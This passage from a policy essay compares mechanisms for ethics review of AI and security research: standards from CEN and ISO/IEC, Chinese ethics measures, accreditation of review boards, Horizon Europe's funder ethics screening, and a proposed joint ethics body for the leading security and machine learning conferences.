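CEN's agreement on ethics assessment is a workshop agreement, which CEN's national members have no duty to adopt, so committees can ignore it. When CEN adopts a full European standard, by contrast, its members must publish it as a national standard and withdraw any that conflict with it.

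There is little public evidence that committees have adopted the CEN agreement. AI and security venues trace their rules to one another, to the codes of the computing societies or to the Menlo Report, rather than to CEN. This doesn't mean the agreement is bad, and some committees may have used it without saying so. But a committee can say it follows the agreement without anyone checking, and faces no consequences for departing from it.

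The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, have more influence with companies. Their ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and society. It covers when in the system's life to do an assessment, how to document the result, and what to consider, including foreseeable uses and misuses. The voice-cloning team could use it to prepare a careful account of the fraud risk, the effects on the recorded speakers and the possible benefits to patients.

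ISO/IEC 42005 covers how an organisation assesses an AI system, so it would not give a conference rules for using that account, choosing ethics reviewers, hearing appeals or deciding whether to publish a paper. Because it is guidance, it also sets no threshold at which a risk becomes unacceptable. It could supply the "evidence from authors" component of a standard but would not cover most of the others.

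Independent auditors can certify an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001, which requires it to assess the impact of its AI systems. Certification can therefore show that a company has a process for assessing impacts, but a company with a sound process can still make a poor decision about a particular model.

China's law and standards are meant to work together. Article 4 of the Measures calls for international, national, industry and group standards on AI ethics, and SESEC expects many to follow. The new ethics society also plans to study norms and promote standards, according to Liu Yin. Its experts could supply the missing standards, and Article 34 allows scientific associations to write detailed guidelines for their own fields. These bodies would not be fully independent of the state, though. CSET notes that all Chinese social organisations are at least quasi-official, because they must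 register with the government and either it or the Party oversees them.

### Accreditation of the reviewers

Accreditors assess the reviewing institution rather than individual studies. In the United States, the main accreditor for research on people is the Association for the Accreditation of Human Research Protection Programs (AAHRPP). An institution first assesses itself against the association's published standards, which cover the organisation, its review board and its researchers. Experienced peers then visit, read records and interview staff, and a council decides whether to grant accreditation. The first accreditation lasts three years and later ones five.

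Accreditation is voluntary. An institution that loses it can still conduct research if it complies with federal law, but its reputation suffers, and sponsors or partner institutions may hesitate to rely on its review board. For AI venues, accreditation has an advantage over law because an accreditor can work across borders and cover a conference that no research regulator oversees.

Peers who visit a board to accredit it can check whether it has a policy on conflicts of interest and whether its minutes show members following it. They and the government have more trouble telling whether the board protects people. The US Government Accountability Office pointed out this gap in a 2023 report and also found that the responsible agencies inspected relatively few of the country's roughly 2,300 boards. It recommended that the agencies bring together experts and other interested parties to examine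 ways of measuring effectiveness. Until someone has such a measure, accreditation mainly certifies that a board is well administered.

Good administration would still be an improvement at many conferences. An accreditor could check that authors received reasons, that ethics reviewers declared their interests and that somebody confirmed that promised changes were made. But conference committees, unlike a university's review board, disband every year, so an accreditor would have to deal with the organisation behind the conference, such as the ACM or the NeurIPS Foundation, and hold it responsible for what each year's chairs did.

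China is also trying a version of this. The Measures encourage organisations to seek certification of their systems for managing AI ethics, and the pilot cities were to test such certification. If public contracts or grants required a certificate, companies would have a reason to get one. They would also have a reason to look for an undemanding certifier, so someone would need to supervise the certifiers.

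### Funders and the power to withhold money

Funders can act while a project is still being planned, and researchers want their funding. Stanford's review used this power within one university, and Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme, uses it across Europe.

Applicants to Horizon Europe complete an ethics self-assessment with a section on AI. They state whether the project will develop, deploy or use AI and, if so, explain any concerns about human rights and values and how they will deal with them. The European Commission's guidance for such projects uses six principles:

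- respect for human agency
- privacy and data governance
- fairness
- the well-being of individuals, society and the environment
- transparency
- accountability and oversight

Independent experts screen proposals with serious ethical issues after the scientific evaluation and before the Commission signs the grant. Complex cases get a fuller assessment. The experts can clear a project, attach conditions or conclude that it is ethically unacceptable, in which case the Commission cannot fund it. Conditions become part of the grant agreement. Before training its model, for example, the voice-cloning team might have to report how it obtained consent. The Commission can also check a project while it is running, and can reduce or terminate the grant for a breach.

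This gives conditions more force than a conference's conditions have, because a conference loses most of its influence once it has published the paper. But the six principles are about as general as China's six subjects, so the experts still have to use their judgement to decide hard cases. Their reports normally go to the applicants and the Commission rather than the public, so other funders can't learn how the experts interpreted a principle.

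A funder's standard also applies only to the research it funds. A company that trains a model with its own money doesn't have to follow it, and much of the most influential AI research now comes from companies. Funders could extend their reach by agreeing on a common form, so that a team funded by two of them would answer one set of questions. They could also require grant holders to disclose their ethics approval and its conditions when submitting a paper. Conference reviewers could then check whether the team had met those conditions, which would connect early review to late review without a new institution.

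### A joint board for conferences

Conferences review research after it is finished, but they cover work from both universities and companies, in any country and whoever funded it. Researchers' careers depend on a small number of conferences, so if the leading ones in a field adopted the same rules, the rules would be hard to avoid.

The four leading security conferences are the best candidates for such an agreement, because they share many reviewers and already have ethics policies. When Hantke and colleagues asked their 20 interviewees about a joint ethics board for all four, support averaged 4.00 out of 5. But the ratings left out feasibility, and a joint board would be hard to put into practice.

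One objection to a joint board was about staff. USENIX Security had 2,385 submissions in 2025. If 4% of them needed a full ethics review, as at ACL conferences in the past, the board would receive about 95 papers from that conference, plus those from the three others it served. Members would also need to work all year because the conferences have different deadlines. Volunteers might accept this for a year or two, but a permanent board would probably need paid staff.

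The other objection was that a joint board would be hard to hold accountable. The conferences belong to four organisations: the ACM, the IEEE, the USENIX Association and the Internet Society. If the board advised against a paper, its authors might not know which of these could correct a mistake. A mistake would also have greater consequences. At present, authors whose work one committee misunderstands can try another conference, though this also lets some people escape a sound objection. A joint board could close all four venues to a paper, so it would need its own appeal panel.

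A compromise would be a joint body that writes policy and leaves decisions about papers to each conference. It would need far fewer people, and authors would know whom to hold responsible for a rejection. It could keep definitions, forms and deadlines stable when the chairs change. It would do less to ensure equal treatment, but it could revise any clause that the committees kept interpreting in opposite ways.

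Such a body would first have to decide what ethics review is for, since the conferences have never stated their goals. The interviewees mainly wanted to raise ethical awareness and prevent the publication of unethical work, and the study identifies a lack of ethics education in the community as a major obstacle. The body would write teaching materials and worked examples if its main goal were awareness, but would set thresholds and check whether reviewers apply them if it were prevention.

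The open wiki that Hantke and colleagues launched is an easy first step, and junior researchers who never sit on a programme committee can contribute to it. Its openness becomes a drawback once authors have to comply with the text, because a page that anyone can edit after a paper is submitted is a poor basis for rejecting that paper. The policy body could solve this by taking a version from the wiki every two or three years, inviting comments on it and publishing it as a dated edition.

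Each conference would then name the edition in its call for papers and list any clauses it had changed. ACM CCS had referred its 2026 authors to USENIX's policy, so when USENIX relaxed that policy for 2027, CCS had to decide whether to follow. If the two conferences owned the text jointly, neither could change it for the other by itself.

The machine learning conferences could adopt a shared standard with less drafting than might be expected, because ICML and TMLR have already adapted their guidelines from those of NeurIPS. They would mainly need to agree on who may change the shared parts. Two of them could begin with an agreement, and other venues could join without waiting for a government or standards body.
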